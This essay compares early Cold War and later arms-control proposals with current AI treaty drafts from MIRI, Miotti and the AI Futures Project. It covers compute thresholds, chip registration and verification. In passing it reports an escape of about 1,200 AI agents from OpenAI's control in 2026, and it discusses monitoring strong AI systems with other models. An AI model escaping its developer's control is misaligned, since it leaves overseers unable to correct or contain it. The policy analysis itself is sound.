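In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report for the State Department. They thought inspecting national nuclear plants would never be enough, so they proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. They left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.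 Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and changed it.

He spoke on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states. The text of the speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), contains three main demands:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could endanger world security, and would inspect and license the rest.
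- States that broke the rules would face penalties fixed in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period's lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) see a "hidden U.S. veto" in the order of the steps. The authority would begin by surveying uranium and other raw materials, so the Soviet Union would reveal secrets at the start. The United States could then abandon the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

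The ban on vetoes drew more public attention. Baruch argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for a long debate in the Security Council. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic" on the day of the speech. Nogee considers it the American joker because Moscow was known to guard its veto, the Acheson-Lilienthal report had managed without the clause, and Western states could, in his view, have punished a violator anyway under the right of self-defence. But secretly building a bomb is not an armed attack, so Baruch had a better legal case than Nogee allows. Baruch's critics were still right about the politics, because punishing the Soviet Union by force would have meant a major war whatever the voting rule.

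Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. States would destroy all of them within three months of its entry into force, and controls would come afterwards. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. Nogee calls it the Soviet joker that the obligation applied equally to every country when only the United States had any weapons to destroy, and the United States would have had no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

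Neither government conceded much. The biggest Soviet change came in November, when the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. Molotov's cable, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, gave the tactical reason that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting control. In October, a Soviet diplomat had told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included Baruch's proposals, according to the newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan failed there.

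Historians still disagree about whether the United States proposed the Baruch Plan sincerely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* describes "an early, serious attempt" at control, while Shane Maddock has argued that Baruch designed his version as a propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence suggests that sincerity varied by person and by month. The group that wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed its plan could work. Baruch was at best weakly committed to an agreement and preferred no deal to a substantial compromise. Truman was interested in early 1946 but lost hope by the middle of the year, and from then on his administration negotiated mainly for propaganda. Nogee doubts that Congress would have approved the plan even if Moscow had accepted it.

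The plan would probably have failed even if every American involved had been sincere. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. A Soviet refusal was close to certain, but that does not prove the Americans were seeking one.

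Zaidi and Dafoe recommend that advocates of international control win over hard-headed officials, who carry weight in government, but expect their support to be fickle. They also note that Baruch had stressed the veto issue so heavily in public that he could hardly compromise on it later. They caution that the comparison with AI rests on a single case and that the technologies differ. Private companies lead in AI, and there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops adding much military advantage, so a leading state may find AI even harder to give up than the bomb.

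### Two demands that succeeded against expectations

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach every European capital. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* notes that the United States and its allies had fielded nothing equivalent. In 1979 NATO offered talks and announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. On 18 November 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which he would cancel the American missiles if Moscow scrapped all of its own in that class.

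Reagan was asking the Soviet Union to destroy hundreds of missiles already in the field in exchange for cancelling American missiles that had not yet arrived. His own secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought it absurd to expect agreement. Critics suspected that the proposal's supporters in the Pentagon liked it for that reason. In July 1982, during a walk in the Swiss mountains, the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise that would let each side keep 75 launchers in Europe. Both capitals rejected it. The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. By January 1984, as Jacobson recorded, Moscow had also broken off the talks on long-range weapons.

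In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than the original proposal by also covering shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country's inspectors visited the other's bases. The proposal had become more attractive to Moscow because the American missiles were now in place, so it would get something real in return. Moscow also now had a leader who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. Reagan signed even though Gorbachev's acceptance dismayed several prominent Western strategists. Their dismay suggests that at least part of the proposal's support had depended on expecting Moscow to refuse.

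Syria accepted an apparently impossible demand much faster. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States prepared to strike the Syrian government. On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, whether Bashar al-Assad could do anything to prevent the strike. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over every chemical weapon within a week, but that he was not about to do it and that it could not be done. The State Department said Kerry had been speaking rhetorically. Russia took up the idea within hours, and Syria agreed. Kerry plainly did not expect Syria to agree when he made the remark, although Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin had discussed something similar a few days before.

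Five days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried most of them out of the country, and an American crew neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, months behind schedule, but the United States did not use the delay as a reason to attack.

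Assad's government hid part of its programme. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that oversees the convention, soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. UN and OPCW investigators held the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme, several times the number he had declared. Removing 1,300 tonnes was still a large gain, but Assad's acceptance was worth less than it appeared in 2013.

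### Five questions about the proposer's conduct

A recipient can check five things without secret intelligence: whether the proposer binds itself equally and at the same time, answers counter-offers, allows enough time, will help pay for compliance, and has said what it will do if the recipient refuses. A proposer that hopes for a refusal has reason to avoid most of these, because reciprocal duties, extra time and money all make a proposal easier to accept.

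| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal | Zero option | Syria, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and simultaneous duties | Equal in the end, but the US disarms last | Equal on paper, but only the US has bombs | Equal in the end, but only Moscow has missiles in place | No, the US gives up only a planned strike |
| Response to counter-offers | Almost none | Inspection added after five months, veto kept | 1982 compromise rejected, interim limits offered in 1983 | Terms worked out with Russia in days |
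| Time | Stages without fixed dates | Three months to destroy all bombs | Two years before deployment, talks resumed later | One week at first, about nine months in practice |
| Help with compliance | Shared plants and peaceful uses | None | Each side pays for its own | Ships, equipment and money |
| Stated result of refusal | None | None | American missiles from 1983 | Air strikes |

The Austrian ultimatum of 1914 would fail every test. Vienna took on no duties of its own, refused to change its terms or extend the deadline, and offered no help. Its note also did not mention war. The answers for the other cases are mixed, and some suggest the wrong conclusion.

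Equality is the hardest of the five to judge. The Soviet plan of 1946 and the one-third troop cut of 1948 both applied the same rule to everyone, but would have hurt the other side far more. The Syrian deal was openly one-sided and still worked. It is more useful to ask what each party would lose at each stage and what it would have left if the process stopped there. The Baruch Plan does worse by that standard than its final goal suggests, because the Soviet Union would have been most exposed at the beginning.

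A proposer's sincerity is hard to judge in the short run from its response to counter-offers. In 1982 the White House turned down a sensible compromise on missiles, and five years later it got everything it had asked for. In 1946 the Soviet Union made a concession on inspection while building its bomb as fast as it could. The length of talks can also mislead, since long talks may reflect patience or the delay that Iklé described.

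Sincerity is harder to fake when a government spends money to help the other side comply. In 2013 the United States paid for ships and chemists because it wanted Syria's chemical weapons gone, and the spending would have been pointless if Syria had kept them. But a government might also pay for inspectors because their reports would help its air force choose targets. An offer of help is most convincing when a neutral body spends the money, or when the money buys things that the recipient needs for compliance and the proposer cannot use for anything else.

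A proposer's stated response to refusal reveals something about its intentions, though not always whether it is sincere. Two years before the zero option, NATO told Moscow that new missiles would follow if talks failed, so Moscow could see the consequences of refusing and respond to them without a war. A threat of air strikes is far closer to the ultimatums of 1914 and 2003, yet in Syria it seems to have been the main reason Assad agreed. A proposer can threaten force and still be sincere, but the threat gives it a justification for war if the demand is refused.

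The answers to these questions can also change within days. On 9 September 2013, Kerry's remark set an impossible deadline and offered no help, and Kerry himself called the idea hopeless. By 14 September, the same idea had a detailed plan behind it. A recipient who had dismissed the remark as a pretext and stopped talking would have missed the deal. It is better to treat the demand as serious and ask for details, as Russia did. An insincere proposer will then have to invent a new objection in public instead of supplying them as a sincere one would.

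### Suspicion between Washington and Beijing

Proposals to limit AI already meet this kind of distrust. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants international limits for two reasons. They say it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China gains whenever everyone else slows down, because it is behind in the most capable models and the chips to run them. They compare the cheating they expect with German evasion of the Versailles treaty after the First World War and with Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control.

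Negotiators can test the charge that a government plans to cheat, because such a government would resist inspection or try to weaken it. The Soviet Union violated some agreements, but it also destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors watched. Dodge and Hochberg think that meaningful verification of an adversary's AI is almost impossible, which would leave Beijing with hardly any way to disprove a charge of cheating.

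The argument that a state that is behind would use a pause to catch up is plausible, but it doesn't help much in judging whether that state is acting in good faith. Such a state has an interest in a pause even if it also fears losing control of AI. The United States also had an interest in the Baruch Plan, and this didn't make Oppenheimer and his colleagues any less sincere.

Some Chinese analysts hold the reverse suspicion, that American talk about AI safety is a cover for containment, a policy of holding back China's development. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and justified this on security grounds. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China objected to the use of technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hinder other countries' AI development. A Chinese reader could find support for this suspicion in Dodge and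 Hochberg's own article, which lists chipmaking machines, chip designs, skilled people and electricity as chokepoints for slowing an adversary. The same controls could serve both safety and containment, so Beijing cannot infer the motive from the policy alone.

Each government could propose terms that it sincerely considered equal but that the other believed were meant to be rejected. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the United States has 10 million advanced AI chips and China has 2 million. A common ceiling of 6 million would force only the United States to cut. A freeze at present levels would restrict both but make a five-to-one American lead permanent, and halving both stocks would leave the ratio unchanged. The troop talks of the 1950s stalled over the same problem.

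Trump's complaint after the September summit, "They want to stop our progress", shows how easily suspicion arises. He made it just after agreeing to the incident channel, which slows nobody's progress, and CBS News does not report whom he meant by "they". He added that a country in the lead does not open its work to others. Yet in 1946 the United States had a complete monopoly on atomic weapons and offered to do so, on terms that protected it until the end. If Beijing does want America to slow down, it could be because it hopes to overtake the United States or because it fears an accident. Its response to a draft agreement would help show which, because a government that mainly wanted to overtake would resist any limit that also stopped its own companies from training stronger models.

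## What the published AI drafts ask of states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted an agreement that would stop companies in every member state from training stronger general-purpose models. MIRI expects superintelligence built with today's methods to end in catastrophe. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would let development continue slowly under American and Chinese supervision. Neither text comes from a government, so nobody can yet accuse a state of writing terms it wants others to reject. But a government that wants an agreement quickly, or wants to be seen asking for one, may well borrow from these drafts.

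### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft. It would ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, and each would build and rehearse a way to halt a dangerous training run. The text is short partly because it leaves the creation of an international agency to check compliance for later negotiation.

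The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it applies to models that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full MIRI draft, estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights (the files that make up a finished model), and no government can recall the copies. Miotti's treaty also bans "human-level" AI, which it defines as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. The leading models of 2026 arguably meet that definition. A state that joined today could therefore be in breach as soon as the treaty entered into force.

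### What MIRI would let states train

MIRI's November 2025 draft revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied a book on the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the same fifteen articles and the same figures.

Article I bans the development and deployment of superintelligence, along with activities that "materially advance" toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the working rules depend on how many operations a training run uses:

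- Up to 10²² operations, developers may train without asking anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must submit their code, data and an estimate of the run's size beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, states must prevent all new training.
- For models that already exist, states must prevent further training above 10²³.

These limits are low. A 100-day run on 10,000 H100 chips would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 35 times the permitted amount. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by 2025, the first being GPT-4, released in 2023. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the technical body that runs the agreement could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. But no company could train another general-purpose model on the scale of GPT-4.

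Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit computation instead, and set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They describe the numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

If a developer trains a model without authorisation and in violation of the limits, one definition in the draft presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. The draft also permits protective actions, up to military strikes, against such attempts. The middle band of the thresholds starts at about a week of training on 16 H100 chips, so a university laboratory that failed to get authorisation might fall under the same presumption as a secret state programme.

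### Sixteen chips

A training limit doesn't work if developers can train on unmonitored chips, so the draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. Running at half its top speed in a low-precision number format, a 16-chip cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored group could therefore do small training runs, but a banned one would take years.

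Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must find all larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Owners may keep their chips and use them remotely. Big data centres can stay where they are, though smaller clusters may have to move. Every planned transfer of AI chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

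A state that registered chip clusters as fast as Scher and colleagues expect in the draft's appendix would miss the 120-day deadline and be in breach of the agreement. They expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100, but those of about 16 only in the second year.

China would probably have particular trouble because its government would have to find smuggled chips whose owners have spent years hiding them. The draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. After four months, it might be hard to tell whether the government had made an honest effort.

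The problem is fairly simple to fix. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative with separate deadlines for different cluster sizes, starting with the largest. They worry that it would give states more time to hide chips, which is a real drawback. But a deadline that honest states cannot meet gives every party grounds to accuse every other of a violation. The draft already uses softer wording elsewhere, requiring states only to make "reasonable efforts" to detect clusters that people later assemble from loose chips.

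New chips are easier to monitor because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under the draft, Taiwan, which many states do not recognise, would declare itself bound without signing, as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

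### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on chips and training runs would not hold for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then after *n* years a run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes

*10²⁴ × 3ⁿ operations.*

After three years the factor is 27, so the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to 16/27, or about 0.6 of an H100, to give the same protection. By MIRI's comparison of an H100 with consumer hardware, that is between two and six home computers, so inspectors would have to search houses to enforce it.

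Article VIII restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. States may not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body classes as prohibited. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery stays legal. Developers whose training runs fall in the monitored band may use only techniques on an approved list.

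This is probably the most burdensome part of the draft, and not only for AI companies. Chip designers and manufacturers would have to stop improving a major product. China would bear an additional burden because its chipmakers are behind, the article restricts advances in fabrication, and the United States could veto any transfer of chipmaking equipment to them. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI, but a Chinese negotiator could object that it also makes the American lead in hardware permanent.

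Verifying the ban would depend on monitoring people. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier work numbers in the hundreds. Inspectors could interview them, track changes in their employment and place auditors in risky organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. They also note that American courts have never settled whether the government may restrict privately created nuclear information by default, as a 1946 law does. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise the same free-speech question across a much larger field.

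### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree on every new decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed. Other parties could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

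Third countries would have to accept a lot. If a group of Brazilian hospitals wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² operations, it would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the technical body had granted an exemption. Brazil would have no say in appointing the director-general and could not stop an amendment lowering the limit.

MIRI's earlier proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, made a new international agency answer to a conference in which every party had a vote. Its council had fifteen members, ten of them elected, and most decisions needed only a majority. If the agency didn't respond to a proposed training run within thirty days, the developer could normally go ahead. Scher and colleagues switched to the current arrangement because fewer vetoes make the agreement easier to adapt, and because they think no AI agreement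 will work unless the United States and China are satisfied with it.

The requirement for consensus also weakens the agreement between the United States and China. A challenge inspection, which the inspected state must allow within 24 hours, needs the approval of the whole Council, so either country can block an inspection on its own territory. Under the earlier draft, a majority could have ordered one. If an inspection is blocked, the later draft relies on each government's spies and satellites, which it expressly protects from interference.

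A state that stays outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, because members would refuse such exports by default. The main reward for joining is that members keep their chips, under supervision, though smaller states may see this as losing something they already had. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

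### The route to an agreement nobody will sign yet

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they kept that sentence in the abstract when they republished *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in conference proceedings in July 2026. They also concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, cost industry and financial markets money, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the danger of authoritarian abuse would also be worse if the race continued, because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

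An appendix describes a possible path to a full agreement. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Each country would start tracking chips within its borders. The two governments would next set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps, and then conclude the full agreement.

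The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the secure channels on this path. The two governments have not agreed on the yearly reports or on notice of training runs. The appendix gives no dates and does not oblige a state that has completed one stage to begin the next.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium while the United States kept its bombs. MIRI's path also puts disclosure before limits, but it is fairer because both countries would disclose at the same time, and neither would have to reveal anything the other could keep secret.

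MIRI explains why it published an end goal that no government wants by arguing that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it, and that governments will then need a text. This is a good reason to write the draft, but a weaker reason to present it as what every smaller step is meant to lead to. A government that might agree to exchange yearly reports could hesitate if it believed the reports would lead to a register of every 17-chip cluster on its territory.

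### Plan A

The AI Futures Project released its proposal in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised it as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the work that contains Plan A, is a year-by-year scenario rather than a legal text, so it has no articles to sign. Its main steps are these:

1. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure and trace existing chips.
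2. The world temporarily stops training new models, while people keep using existing ones.
3. Training resumes in licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. Companies publish their algorithms and training methods, and give others access to their models, but keep the weights secret.
4. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount.
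5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030.

The AI Futures Project calls the third step "total research transparency". If one country can see everything another is working on, it can object to a dangerous method before anyone uses it. It can also copy whatever works, so neither country gains much by rushing ahead in secret. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, each country would still regulate its own companies, and there would be no global regulator. Every government could use the published information to check what the others were doing.

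If a company found a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models, Plan A would require it to publish the method, while MIRI's draft could make publishing it illegal. A reader of the Plan A announcement argued that open publication would speed up the discoveries that make large data centres unnecessary. The AI Futures Project replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, but through joint regulation of research that everyone can see.

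Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the two governments would discuss when to raise the ceiling and which methods to ban, and perhaps agree. One critical review is titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, and that doubt seems fair on this point. Under MIRI's consensus rule, it is at least clear that nothing changes if Washington and Beijing disagree.

China has a clear reason to accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out. (The blog's author wrote parts of the scenario.) The United States, however, has to give up its lead, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario more or less assumes the government does what his group recommends. The actual president said in September 2026 that he would not put on the brakes. Kokotajlo tried to answer that objection in Semafor by saying that his group was "not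 exactly de-growthers" and that countries must avoid the risks of AI if they want its abundance.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if such a plan happens, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15 percent.

### Why Plan A does not stop for good

The AI Futures Project calls a full stop to developing stronger AI "Plan S". It thinks even a well-run stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and set off another race.

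Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons why an agreement would work only for a limited time. First, arms agreements end. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted about two years. Second, a state could hide some of its chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project might reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Third, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a computer of the size a university might own could train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not find every such machine. The parties should therefore get what they need from the agreement while it holds.

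The record of broken treaties also counts against Plan A, which needs Washington and Beijing to cooperate closely for over a decade, through changes of government and whatever happens over Taiwan. If they fell out in 2034, they would resume the race with far stronger models and more data centres than they would have had after a full stop. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk and would address it by arranging in advance for the destruction of the new computing capacity. A full stop that collapsed after eight years would at least have kept the danger at today's level until then.

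MIRI also objects to using very capable AI for safety research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to use. Plan A would address this by confining the systems to guarded data centres and having other AI models monitor them. Nobody has tried this with systems that strong, so neither side can show it is right.

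MIRI's agreement is the closest of the drafts to Plan S, but it isn't meant to be permanent either. It would last until, for example, researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project treats a full stop as a serious option and says it "might even be better than Plan A". It considers a full stop preferable if the deal is likely to be stable and building stronger AI early adds little to safety.

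### Agreeing now on when to stop

A government that refuses to halt training today might promise to halt if certain danger signs appear. A conditional agreement would specify in advance signs such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, and commit the parties to a response. The escape of about 1,200 agents at OpenAI in 2026 could already have met that condition, so the exact wording would matter a great deal.

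Miotti's draft includes one useful requirement, that every state regularly test whether it can stop a training run at short notice. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions that governments may prefer steps that only keep a later shutdown possible, and that MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for such steps. MIRI advises against waiting for a warning sign, because it might come too late. Once a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which is more intrusive.

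In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for their use to be a problem. Astral Codex Ten notes that coding agents took over quickly in early 2026, and an agreement signed now would probably need some control over use from the start. That strengthens MIRI's case against delay. But a government that makes a conditional promise has to do very little until the condition is met, and rehearsing shutdowns and registering large data centres would be useful under any of the drafts.

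### The drafts side by side

| | Compute cap, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 | Plan A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each state gives up | All systems above 10²⁴ operations, including existing ones | New training above 10²⁴, unmonitored clusters above 16 chips, much AI and chip research | Secret frontier research, its own choice of pace, any hope of a decisive lead |
| What it gets | Rivals under the same cap, benefit-sharing still to be negotiated | Assurance about rivals, existing models, a supply of monitored chips | Assurance about rivals, steadily stronger models, a share of the new wealth |
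| What must exist first | Very little, since the agency comes later | A technical body, inspectors, new national laws | A count of chips, licensed data centres, monitoring technology |
| Who must join | Open to all states | The US and China first, then nearly everyone | The US, China, and others with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain |
| When the limits end | When the agency can build advanced AI safely | When safety research has a long record of success | Gradually, with superintelligence around 2040 |

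### What a government could do now

The drafts mix demands that a willing government could meet within weeks with others that no government knows how to meet.

| Demand | Could a government meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres with 10,000 chips or more | Today | Their size and power use make them hard to hide |
| Give notice of very large training runs | Today | Few companies can carry them out |
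| Halt training above a fixed size at known companies | Today, with a law | The sites and owners are known |
| Track new chips from the factory | Today for most chips | A few companies dominate production |
| Publish frontier training methods | Partly today | Companies know their methods, but outsiders cannot yet check that nothing is missing |
| Show continuously what declared chips are doing | In some years, except with inspectors on site or chips switched off | Remote monitoring is not yet secure enough |
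| Register every cluster above 16 chips | In about two years, by MIRI's estimate | Small clusters look like ordinary equipment |
| Prove that no secret cluster or research team exists | Not on present knowledge | Nobody can inspect everywhere |
| Show that superintelligence would be safe | Not on present knowledge | Researchers have no accepted method |

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats the United States as if the president could simply give orders. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear claims about property and constitutional rights. The objection applies even more strongly to MIRI's draft, which would move privately owned chips and forbid research. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could seize property and pay for it,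 as the Constitution allows, but owners could contest the price and the purpose for years.

Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

The two main proposals differ most in how they treat chips that nobody finds. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China had 2 million advanced chips, the invented figure used earlier, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 30,000 chips. If these were all H100s in one place, running at the speed MIRI assumes, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in under ten hours. A state would have to scatter them to avoid detection by satellite, which would slow them down considerably, but it could still easily complete a banned training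 run.

Plan A can tolerate hidden chips for some years, because the open projects would have most of the world's chips and would stay ahead of a secret one. MIRI's agreement depends on nobody crossing a fixed threshold, so the absolute number of hidden chips matters, as Scher and colleagues argue. The draft therefore requires each state to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips. A government that had found 98.5 percent of its chips and was still searching could be a cooperative partner under Plan A, but it would violate the MIRI draft if any of the rest were in a cluster that large.

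## Setting obligations that enough states will accept

The more an agreement demands, the fewer governments are likely to join it. Political scientists call an agreement "deep" if it requires parties to depart far from what they would have done anyway. A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations is very deep, while a promise to report serious AI accidents is shallow. An AI agreement needs some depth to be worth having and enough members to work, and researchers disagree about how much of one must be given up to get the other.

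### Why a good compliance record can mislead

Governments keep most of the treaties they join. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that punishment had little to do with this. They attributed most violations to unclear treaty text, states' lack of capacity to carry it out, or changed circumstances. If so, advice and money would work better than sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with an analogy to school orchestras. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has made no cuts. She hears no difference and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years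 negotiating one that they expect the parties to break.

The American-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s fit this account because they required little that the two governments had not already planned. The first agreement on long-range missiles froze each side's land-based launchers at the number already built or under construction. The second, SALT II, let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was far more ambitious and had far more trouble. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent heavier than announced.

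Downs and his co-authors also calculated how much punishment a deeper deal needs. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut them by 5 percent, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to stop either from cheating. Even the threat of a permanent trade war can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

A deep AI agreement needs strong responses to cheating, but a government looking for a reason to attack could misuse them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles seems to count against the need for such responses, since it was deep but had no built-in penalties. Downs and colleagues suspect that the arms treaties of that period were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons no longer exists. That explanation is more convincing for the treaties of the 1990s than for the 1987 treaty, which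 Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union ended. The Chayes view also fits some AI obligations well, since a state that misses MIRI's 120-day deadline for finding small chip clusters may lack the inspectors.

### Barrett's eight states

States can avoid a treaty's burdens by not joining. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett asks how many will join when nobody can force them to. His model describes problems such as pollution, where states that stay out still benefit from the efforts of those that join.

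Suppose there are eight states. Each state that complies pays a cost *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. If *k* states comply, the payoffs are

*to a member: b × k − c*

*to an outsider: b × k.*

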